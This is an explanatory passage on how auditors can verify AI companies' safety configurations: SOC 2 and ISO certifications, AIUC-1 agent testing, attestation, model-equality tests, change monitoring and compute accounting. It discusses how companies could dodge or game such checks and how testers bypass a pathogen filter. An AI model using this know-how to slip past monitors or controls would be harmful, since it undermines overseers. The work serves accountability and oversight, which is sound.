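Even a perfect sample can represent only the records on the list it was drawn from. Accountants guard against missing records by comparing totals. For example, a company's record of its cash has to agree with its bank's, and an unexplained difference means at least one of the two records is wrong.

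An AI company has a few totals of this kind. For example, an auditor can compare the number of requests the company billed with the number its classifier scored. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors at AAL-3 account for all of a developer's major computing use, to rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. A company that can't explain its computing use may be misleading the auditor or may not fully understand its own activities.

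These comparisons are weaker evidence than a bank statement if the company supplies both totals. They also show only that the classifier scored a request, not that it gave the right score. There is no independent record of the harms that a safeguard should have prevented.

### Who writes the criteria

US rules require managers to judge their financial controls against a recognised framework, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to use the same one. The usual example is the framework of COSO, a US committee of sponsoring organisations. The body that writes the framework must follow a due process that includes distributing it widely for public comment, so a company can't pass by meeting standards it wrote for itself.

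Frontier AI companies largely write their own safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. They note that some frameworks, including Meta's and OpenAI's, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released. Under such a rule, a company could accept more risk without changing its written policy if a competitor had already released a similarly risky model.

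For this reason, Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. For example, a company might promise "testing before every major release" in its framework, then test for one afternoon and decide for itself which releases are major. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security, but an accurate review of a weak policy could too.

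Compliance reviews can still be useful. They can show a board whether staff follow the policy it approved, which it may not otherwise know. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Competitors may feel less pressure to rush out untested models if they can see that others are keeping their promises.

Many promises are too loose to audit as written. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" a risk. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to handle such wording. The reviewer can apply the framework as it stands and decide what "sufficiently" means. She can translate it into a list of controls and check each one. One control might be that a named group signs a written decision before release, citing test results and a limit fixed in advance. Or she can translate the framework into processes and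 rate how mature each one is. The list of controls is the easiest to check, but whoever writes it is in effect writing the audit criteria, so a company that writes it alone can make a demanding promise easy to meet.

The IAASB's standard for non-financial subjects allows custom criteria more freely than the US rules on financial controls, so it better suits an audit against a company's own framework. Custom criteria are still unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and the auditor must warn readers in the report if the criteria serve a special purpose. The engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria. An auditor who discovers partway through that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean conclusion if she stays.

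*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets a stated set of norms. It argues that naming the criteria makes the result easier to interpret. This won't help readers who don't look up the criteria and remember only that the company passed.

The more ambitious response is to write common standards. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. They want auditors to set the criteria in advance, with experts filling gaps in existing laws and standards. Under their proposal, an independent body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would set standards for auditors and oversee their work.

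They also warn that companies may learn to satisfy the measure without reducing the risk, and that standards that take years to revise can't keep up with AI that changes in months. They propose keeping the goals general and lasting while the tests change, and letting auditors choose their own metrics and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. But the more freedom each auditor has, the harder it becomes to compare results across companies, and comparability was a main reason for wanting common standards.

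Until common criteria exist, an auditor's report can treat whether a company met its own rule and whether that rule is strict enough as separate questions. She might report that a chatbot company's classifier met the company's rule of catching 95 per cent of harmful requests, and state separately that she knows of no outside standard for judging whether 95 per cent is enough.

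## Which methods come from cybersecurity auditing?

Cybersecurity auditors work from published criteria and have long examined settings, permissions and change records. They report on a service company's controls, certify its management system, compare its settings with a secure baseline, and hire people to break in. An AI auditor can borrow all four practices, but each would lead her to a quite different conclusion about the chatbot company whose pathogen classifier is too loose.

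### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an accountant gives an opinion on how a service company, such as a cloud host, protects the data it handles for customers. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and correctly).

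A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively they operated over a period, which avoids a weakness of US opinions on financial controls, which apply only to the last day of the year. But the period can be short. The Type 2 report on the Verbum Suite of OneMeta, a software company, covers August to October 2024, so it would not show a control that failed in November. The report also includes management's responses to the exceptions the auditor noted, so a careful reader learns more from it than from a pass mark. The public seldom sees these details. SOC 2 reports are restricted to parties who know enough about the system to understand them, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*.

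The company describes the system it wants examined, and the auditor's opinion covers only that system. If the chatbot company described only its public app, the opinion wouldn't cover a separate platform for contractors, like the ones where Anthropic's classifiers failed to run.

Suppliers can also fall outside the audit's boundary. Under the "carve-out method", the report identifies an important supplier but excludes that supplier's controls. Suppose the chatbot company rents its pathogen classifier from another firm. The auditor checks how the chatbot company oversees that firm, but doesn't examine how the firm retrains the classifier. To learn about the retraining, a reader must ask for the firm's own audit report, which may exclude the controls of its suppliers.

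The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. A bank that buys the chatbot might choose how strict the filter is for its own staff. The provider's auditor can confirm that the strictness setting works, but she doesn't know which value the bank chose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) therefore has auditors confirm that a customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits, and that independent assessments cover the customer's own configuration of the AI service.

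In a Type 2 examination, the auditor judges whether the controls were good enough for the company to keep its commitments to customers. If the chatbot company promised only to protect their data, the examination might not cover the classifier, because explaining how to make a pathogen doesn't expose customer data. If the classifier is in scope, the auditor will probably test how the company controls changes to it. She could find that every threshold change she sampled, including the increase from 0.5 to 0.8, had the required approval, but that wouldn't show how many more harmful requests the classifier now misses.

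The AICPA has proposed new criteria that deal with AI more directly. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, and the poisoning of training data. If approved, the criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Points of focus are aids to judgment, and an auditor doesn't have to address every one, so two firms could test "model monitoring" very differently. The AICPA is also consulting on how a company must describe its system, according to isaacobannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. This could matter as much for AI companies as the new points of focus, since the audit won't cover a route to the model that the description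 leaves out.

### When hundreds of reports look alike

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of faking the evidence behind its customers' security reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the startup also wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without checking. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

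These are allegations, and similar wording proves little by itself because SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard text. If the accusers are right, both the evidence and the auditors were unreliable, and a better audit scope would not have helped.

*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, also in the *Journal of Accountancy*, describes an alert that the AICPA issued in May 2026 to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the alert, one SOC 2 file is often too little to show whether a firm designed its work around each client's risks. If a firm finishes its engagements implausibly fast, reviewers may compare several, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests mean that the firm did not tailor its work to each client. The AICPA calls such engagements "nonconforming", meaning they fall short of professional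 standards.

The same comparison would work on AI audits. Two AI companies will rarely have the same classifiers, routes to their models and people in charge of them, so an auditor who runs identical tests at both has probably not looked closely at either. According to the earlier *Journal of Accountancy* article, rushed SOC 2 examiners may also rely too much on the client's word.

### Certified management systems

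ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An outside certification body audits the system in two stages. The consultancy Nexurion describes stage 1 as a paper review of the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, and a statement of which of the standard's controls apply. The system then has to operate and produce records before stage 2. A company that passes gets a certificate, and the auditors return every year of a three-year cycle.

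A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certification bodies. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body, explains that it adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* also lists principles of impartiality among the standard's topics.

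Neither standard limits the share of harmful requests that a filter may miss. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system rather than the behavior of an AI agent. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate even if one of its filters misses too many harmful requests.

Suppose the chatbot company's risk committee responds to the complaints about biology homework by requiring the classifier to catch only 80 per cent of harmful requests, down from 95. The minutes contain a risk assessment, the reasons for the decision, and the name of the executive who accepted the extra risk. An engineer then raises the threshold to 0.8 with a colleague's approval, and the next monthly test confirms that the classifier catches 80 per cent.

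The certifier's auditor reads all of this and finds that the company assessed a risk, made a decision, recorded it and measured the result. Four times as many harmful requests now reach the model, but nobody has lied to her or broken a rule, and she has little reason to object.

A well-qualified auditor might still ask how the committee decided the extra risk was acceptable, and whether anyone on it understood pathogens. If the assessment had ignored the worst outcome, she could report that as a failure to meet the standard. The competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 could make a difference here. But she can't replace the company's 80 per cent with her own number, because the standard leaves that decision to the company.

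### Comparing settings with a secure baseline

A secure baseline is a list of settings and the values they should have. The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, publishes baselines for widely used operating systems and cloud services. A program reads each setting from a live system, compares it with the list and reports any differences. A person decides whether each difference is justified. The program can read every setting on every machine it reaches, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

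For AI, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a model provider to have a formal, approved baseline for each type of model, from data collection to the model's retirement. Under its guidelines, the auditor confirms that deployed systems follow the baseline and that the provider can detect departures from it, such as unauthorised changes. The provider should also revalidate its controls after a significant model update. Revalidation would catch a failure like that of Shire and Kim's Mistral probe, which a simple comparison of settings would miss.

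A scan of the chatbot company, before the committee lowered its target, might have produced these invented results.

| Setting | Baseline | Found | Could every company use the same baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier active on each listed route | On | Off for staff tools | Yes |
| Logging of scores and blocked requests | On | On | Yes |
| Accounts able to change the threshold | Named individuals only | One shared account | Yes |
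| Classifier threshold | 0.5 or lower | 0.8 | No |

The threshold is the exception because its meaning depends on the classifier. A threshold of 0.5 on one company's classifier may be as strict as 0.8 on another's, whereas a minimum password length of 14 characters means the same on any computer. A baseline shared by many AI companies would therefore have to specify a result, such as the share of a named test set that the classifier must catch. Someone would have to run the test to check this, because a program can't read the result from a settings file.

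A company can write its own baseline and include the threshold, but then it can again choose criteria that are easy to meet. Once the risk committee approves 0.8, the engineers update the baseline and the scan shows no difference.

### Penetration tests as evidence

Penetration testers might find that requests from an old partner's account still reach the model without passing through the classifier. A scan would miss this if the inventory didn't list the account's route.

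An auditor can use a red-team or penetration test as evidence about the company's process by finding out who did the testing, what was off limits, which findings led to repairs, and whether anyone repeated the attacks afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance takes this approach in its guidelines, which call for model providers to run regular red-team exercises against their input and output filters, including attacks in other languages and in media other than text. Providers are also expected to use the findings to improve the filters. For companies that build products on AI models, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors look for records of red-teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists.

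She can also use the test to judge how strong a control is if she knows how much effort the testers needed. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful request past the pathogen classifier has a 5 per cent chance of success at the old threshold and a 20 per cent chance at the new one. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

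| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5 | Chance of at least one success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 92% | more than 99.99% |

A team that makes 50 attempts will almost certainly get past the classifier at either threshold, so "the testers bypassed the filter" would be true of both. But the first success takes an average of 20 attempts at the old threshold and 5 at the new one. These averages assume that attempts are independent, whereas real testers learn from their failures and reuse whatever works. The auditor should still ask how many attempts the testers made, how much time they had, and what they knew about the filter.

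### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance brings these practices together in its AI Controls Matrix. Each entry is a short requirement, such as "Establish security boundaries for agents", followed by steps for the auditor. The steps differ for companies that make models, companies that build applications on them, and customers that use those applications.

This division helps close the gaps that carved-out suppliers and customer-operated controls leave in a SOC 2 report. For example, the model provider's auditor checks that the provider has a baseline and follows it. The customer's auditor checks that the customer's settings match the provider's recommended secure configuration and that someone logs any departures. If both auditors do these checks, the bank's choice of filter strictness no longer goes unaudited.

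Auditors using the matrix also check the scope of the reports a company already holds, which may be the matrix's most useful advice for a buyer who has been given certificates. If a model provider has a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor should confirm that both cover the provider's training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. At an application provider, the auditor should check whether the reports cover AI-specific risks.

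However, the requirements are broad. The guidelines require a model provider to monitor how well its input filter works, using metrics suited to adversarial inputs, but they don't specify a result it must reach. The chatbot company could meet that requirement by measuring its 80 per cent every month and reviewing it on schedule.

### SOC 2 with quarterly tests of agents

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step, though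 Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 audits.

AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls, which cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in their safeguards and works with the company to close them. According to Schellman, an accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

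Sensiba, another audit firm with an interest in selling the service, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs before AIUC can issue a certificate. If auditors do this thoroughly, AIUC-1 comes closer to a full configuration audit than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it links configuration records to test results. An auditor could see in the records that the threshold had moved to 0.8, and could use the test results to find out how much more was getting through.

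How much a certificate proves depends on what AIUC tested. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for third-party testing, at least every three months, for harmful outputs such as high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception. But Zeltser warns that some of the safety and society requirements rest on judgment, and that documents alone can satisfy them. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Desai warns more generally that customers may mistake narrow findings from an AI assessment for an endorsement of the whole system.

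AIUC's position is awkward because it writes the standard, helps companies prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Desai argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review, and AIUC's help in closing gaps seems at least close to that. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certificates would cost them money, since they would have to pay for the losses. That answer is reasonable for harms that lead to insurance claims, such as an agent issuing thousands of mistaken refunds. It is much weaker for a pathogen made with a chatbot's help, because the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay and investigators might never trace it to the chatbot.

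The Cloud Security Alliance now recognises AIUC-1 certificates in its public STAR Registry, where buyers can look up a provider's security credentials. This makes the certificates easier to find, but it isn't an independent endorsement because, according to Sensiba, the alliance helped develop the standard.

The quarterly tests are the offering's main improvement over an annual audit. But buyers have to ask for them, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser points out. If an engineer loosens a threshold the day after a test, AIUC's testers would not notice until the next one, up to three months later.

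## How can an auditor tell that the configuration shown is the one in use?

The chatbot company shows its auditor a settings file in which the pathogen classifier's threshold is 0.5. The running system might use a different file, which is a problem of **identity**. Even if it uses this one, an engineer could change the threshold next week, which is a problem of **persistence**. The company might also run a second copy of the chatbot that it hasn't mentioned, which is a problem of **completeness**. An auditor can solve one of these problems without solving the others. For example, she could prove what one server is running without knowing that another server exists.

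### Comparing a live model with a reference copy

An outsider with a trusted copy of a model can check, without the company's help, whether the live service runs that model. She sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. She can't just look for identical answers, because models pick their words partly at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that even with that randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy.

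Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match, and then calculate

discrepancy = (average similarity among the copy's answers) + (average similarity among the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the service's answers resemble the copy's answers as much as the copy's answers resemble one another, and the discrepancy is close to zero. To decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious, the auditor can repeatedly mix the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the discrepancy. If the models differ, the original discrepancy should be larger than nearly all the recalculated ones.

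In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected alterations such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the deviations were as large as the difference between two unrelated models. Together AI's services passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. A failed test doesn't prove bad faith, since a provider can change a model's answers by compressing it to save money or by making a mistake in its settings.

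Partial replacement is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that text-only tests lose much of their power when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes progress by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, allowing for the provider's ordinary settings, and counting the answers that still look odd. When services replaced one answer in ten, a test of 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, detected the replacement at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases and between 0 and 42 per cent of the time in the other three. On 26 services that made no replacements, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent.

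These tests are most useful against resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

These tests are much less useful for checking a configuration. *API-TAIL* treats a provider's default system prompt and sampling settings as legitimate variation, so by design it ignores some changes that a configuration auditor would want to detect. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model in 78 per cent of trials, but a small change in the same model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, in only 8 per cent. It flagged a large change in reasoning effort in 61 per cent, so changes to some settings are easier to detect than others.

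These tests would probably miss a change in the pathogen classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, because ordinary prompts score well below both values and go through to the same model. To test the threshold itself, the auditor can run a private set of requests through a copy of the classifier and keep those that score between 0.5 and 0.8. A live system with the threshold at 0.5 will block all of them, while one at 0.8 will let them through. A handful of these requests can be enough to distinguish the two settings, as long as the model itself would answer them. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the model's refusal for a block by the classifier.

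The auditor still needs a trustworthy copy of the model or classifier. Anyone can download Llama, but only the developer can supply a closed model or its private classifier. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 use their deeper access to develop statistical signatures of the models they examine, then check whether the deployed models match. If the company supplied the wrong copy for the audit, the auditors would see a mismatch.

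### Signed fingerprints of settings

An auditor with access to the company's servers can check more exactly by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a secure method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The auditor calculates the hash of the settings file she reviewed, and the manager who approved the settings digitally signs it. Later she calculates the hash of the file on the live server. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

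*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts such a check at the point of release. Before a model or other file enters a trusted environment, a gate verifies any signatures and records of origin that come with it. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the decision. An auditor could test the gate by submitting a harmless file with an invalid signature.

A signature proves little if nobody knows whose key produced it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concludes from Sigstore, a system for signing software, that signatures become meaningful in practice only alongside verified identities and public records that others can monitor.

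A matching fingerprint shows that the right file is on the server, but the running program may not follow it. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a separate flag switched off the blocking, and a fingerprint of the classifier's own settings might have matched throughout. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the fingerprint as completely as raising the threshold does, so someone has to look at each mismatch. If a company engineer reads the fingerprint out to the auditor, the auditor is still relying on the company's word.

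### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the auditor relies on hardware instead of the engineer. When a program loads into a secure enclave, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the company can't extract. The auditor checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key, then compares the fingerprint with that of the software she reviewed.

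Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a safety test inside an enclave. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The statement then goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model inside an enclave gets signed proof that the audited model is answering.

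Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, largely because the enclave had no graphics processor. Newer chips have removed most of this extra cost for small models. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia chip with its enclave features on, and lost less than 3 per cent of throughput under a heavy load. *OpenPcc* (2026), a system that attests both ordinary and graphics processors, added less than 10 per cent to the time per request on a model of the same size.

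Current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful frontier models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a recap from the research group FAR.AI. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that needs no enclave and can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says they slow the model by several orders of magnitude, though FAR.AI reports that researchers have been reducing this slowdown.

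A configuration auditor can ask the company to attest a control without attesting the model behind it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the code that applies a safety filter inside an enclave and left the main model, GPT-5.1, outside. Each answer came with a signed statement that the declared filter code had run. In simulated attacks, the check detected altered filter code in all 10 attempts, and altered statements or answers in all 200. Responses took about 34 per cent longer on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

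That experiment also shows why an auditor has to check exactly what an attestation covers. The content filter, Llama Guard, ran on an outside service that the enclave's code called. The signed statement covered the code that made the call, but not Llama Guard's weights. *API-TAIL* or a similar test might help check those weights, but with less certainty than a fingerprint.

Attestation can cover much more of a configuration. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which it includes the storage attached to the software and the commands that start it. A loader also checks the model's weights and configuration against expected fingerprints before the model can start. The auditor should still ask whether the service can accept new settings after startup, because a fingerprint taken at startup won't reflect them.

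A valid attestation shows which settings are running, but not whether they are adequate. The chatbot company could truthfully attest a threshold of 0.8, and its classifier would still miss 20 per cent of harmful requests. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in the test data, although every attestation that it had run was valid. The researchers warn against advertising such an attestation as proof of safety.

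The auditor also has to trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers have found vulnerabilities in enclaves, and suggest running an audit on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks any one of the enclaves can expose the secrets.

### Checking that the settings stay the same

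An auditor who confirms the threshold on Monday has not established that it is still in use on Tuesday. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a company as often as that part tends to change.

| Pace of change | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, release rules | Once or twice a year |
| Occasional | Training runs, new releases, serious incidents | After each event |
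| Fast | Thresholds, routing, behavior of the live service | Continuous automated monitoring |

Annual reviews are too infrequent for settings. Suppose someone weakens a control for 14 days in a year, and the auditor checks it on n days chosen at random. Each check has a 14 in 365 chance of falling within the bad fortnight, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 14/365)ⁿ

| Random daily checks in a year | Chance of catching the 14-day lapse |
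|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 52 | 87% |
| 77 | 95% |

The formula assumes that a check made during the lapse always detects the weakened control. If such a check detects it only three times in four, 52 checks catch the lapse about 78 per cent of the time.

Evenly spaced checks are better at catching accidental lapses. A check every seven days will catch any 14-day lapse, whereas 52 checks at random times over a year would miss it 13 per cent of the time. But the company can predict a fixed schedule, so an auditor who is worried about deliberate lapses needs to add a few surprise checks to the weekly ones.

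#### Automatic alerts

Software can check much more often than a person. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave for the first token of its reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so a program compared the averages of consecutive sets of 24 requests and flagged only large jumps. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of further training, and at GPT-4.1's prices it costs about $0.14 a year for each service.

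The program flagged 37 suspected changes, but Chauvin and colleagues couldn't confirm them. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, disclosed the probabilities it needs. Auditors can best use it as a cheap way to decide when to investigate.

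Chauvin and colleagues and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) both compare a service with its own earlier behavior, and both count edits to a system prompt among the changes to detect. But moving the chatbot company's threshold doesn't affect how the model continues the letter "x". To detect that change, the auditor needs a program inside the company that regularly compares the live settings with the fingerprint she approved. The program should send its alerts directly to her, because if they go only to the company, she will hear about a change only when the company decides to tell her.

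#### Conclusions that expire

An alert doesn't help readers who still have an older report, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to remain valid only while its assumptions hold. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety configuration and means of deployment it covers, and which kinds of change require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. The company would also have to warn the auditor of planned changes. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organization must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

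For the pathogen classifier, the auditor might write that her conclusion lapses if the threshold rises above 0.5, or if the company replaces the classifier or the model, or opens a new route to the model. Lowering the threshold would make the filter stricter, so a conclusion about harmful requests could still stand. She should also set an expiry date, because attackers keep finding new methods even when the company changes nothing.

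It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI, and that auditors shouldn't overreact to small changes. If every change counted, a company that updates its model every month could spend most of the year without a valid certificate, and readers would learn to ignore the lapses. Auditors could limit this by letting parts of a conclusion expire separately. For example, a new model would invalidate the finding about how much the classifier catches, but not the finding that two people approve every threshold change.

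### Looking for systems the auditor was not shown

Suppose the chatbot company has 20 routes to its model and lists 19 of them. The auditor can check all 19 every day and never find the 20th. To look for it, she needs information from outside the list.

**Compute accounting** checks the jobs a developer reports against the total capacity of its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as a way to prove a negative, for instance that a developer has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer accounts for every job its data centers ran, shows that none contributed to such a model, and shows that the jobs add up to the data centers' total capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the verifier must know the total from another source, because a developer that supplies both the jobs and the total can leave the same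 chips out of each.

For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If the company's records account for only 200 million, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 16 million. Some chips may have been idle or broken, but the company should be able to show that.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish accounts of how they allocate their compute and have third-party auditors check them. The aim is to make it possible to slow AI development, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the records a company would keep, including each job's type, user, model and chip-hours. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough for a company with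 a strong motive to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

If that meant 6 per cent of all computing, it would equal 6,000 of the 100,000 chips running all quarter. Compute accounting may be precise enough to rule out the largest secret training runs, but it is far too coarse to find an unfiltered copy of the chatbot that serves a few dozen people, which might need 50 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the total.

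Electricity use could provide some of the independent information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power use and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a real chip. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, if those recordings are corrupt, the program can miss training with no sign of a problem, so an auditor would need to supervise the recording. Both methods look for training, and neither can show whether a safety filter is on.

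**Tamper-evident logs** make it hard to change old entries undetected. In a simple version, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so a company that alters an old entry must also recompute every later one to hide the change. It can't do this unnoticed if it regularly publishes the latest fingerprint or gives it to the auditor. Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates that identify websites, uses a more efficient version of this design.

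Most logs aren't guaranteed to be complete or to reveal tampering. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that programmers write ordinary logs to help them fix faults, and each piece of software records whatever its programmer chose. The paper calls for audit records to be "complete by construction", which in practice could mean that an agent can't act until the system has saved a record. This prevents gaps in the records of systems that use the log, but actions in a system that nobody connected to it would still be missing.

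**Unannounced inspections**, which are part of AAL-4, give the company no time to prepare. An inspector could choose servers at random and compare their fingerprints with the approved fingerprint. If 5 per cent of the servers run something else, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95 per cent of the time. The inspector has to choose from all the servers in the building rather than from the company's list.

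**Protected whistleblowing** is probably the most direct way to learn of a small hidden system, because somebody has to build and run it. If ten employees know about it and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of telling the auditor, the chance that at least one will is about 65 per cent. But colleagues face the same pressures, so the true figure could be much lower. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees and, at AAL-4, rewards for disclosing unaccounted-for computing. A tip isn't proof, but the auditor can use it to decide which building, account or team to examine.

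### Why auditors find mistakes more easily than concealment

Mistakes happen whether or not an auditor will see them. If 5 per cent of changes lack approval because engineers are careless, about 5 per cent of the changes in a random sample will lack it too. Careless people also leave inconsistencies, such as a bill for requests that the classifier never scored, and they usually answer questions honestly.

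Someone who wants to conceal a problem can influence which records exist and whether they agree. The formulas for random checks then no longer apply, because they hold only if every day, server or record could be selected. Having more auditors read more of the same records won't solve this.

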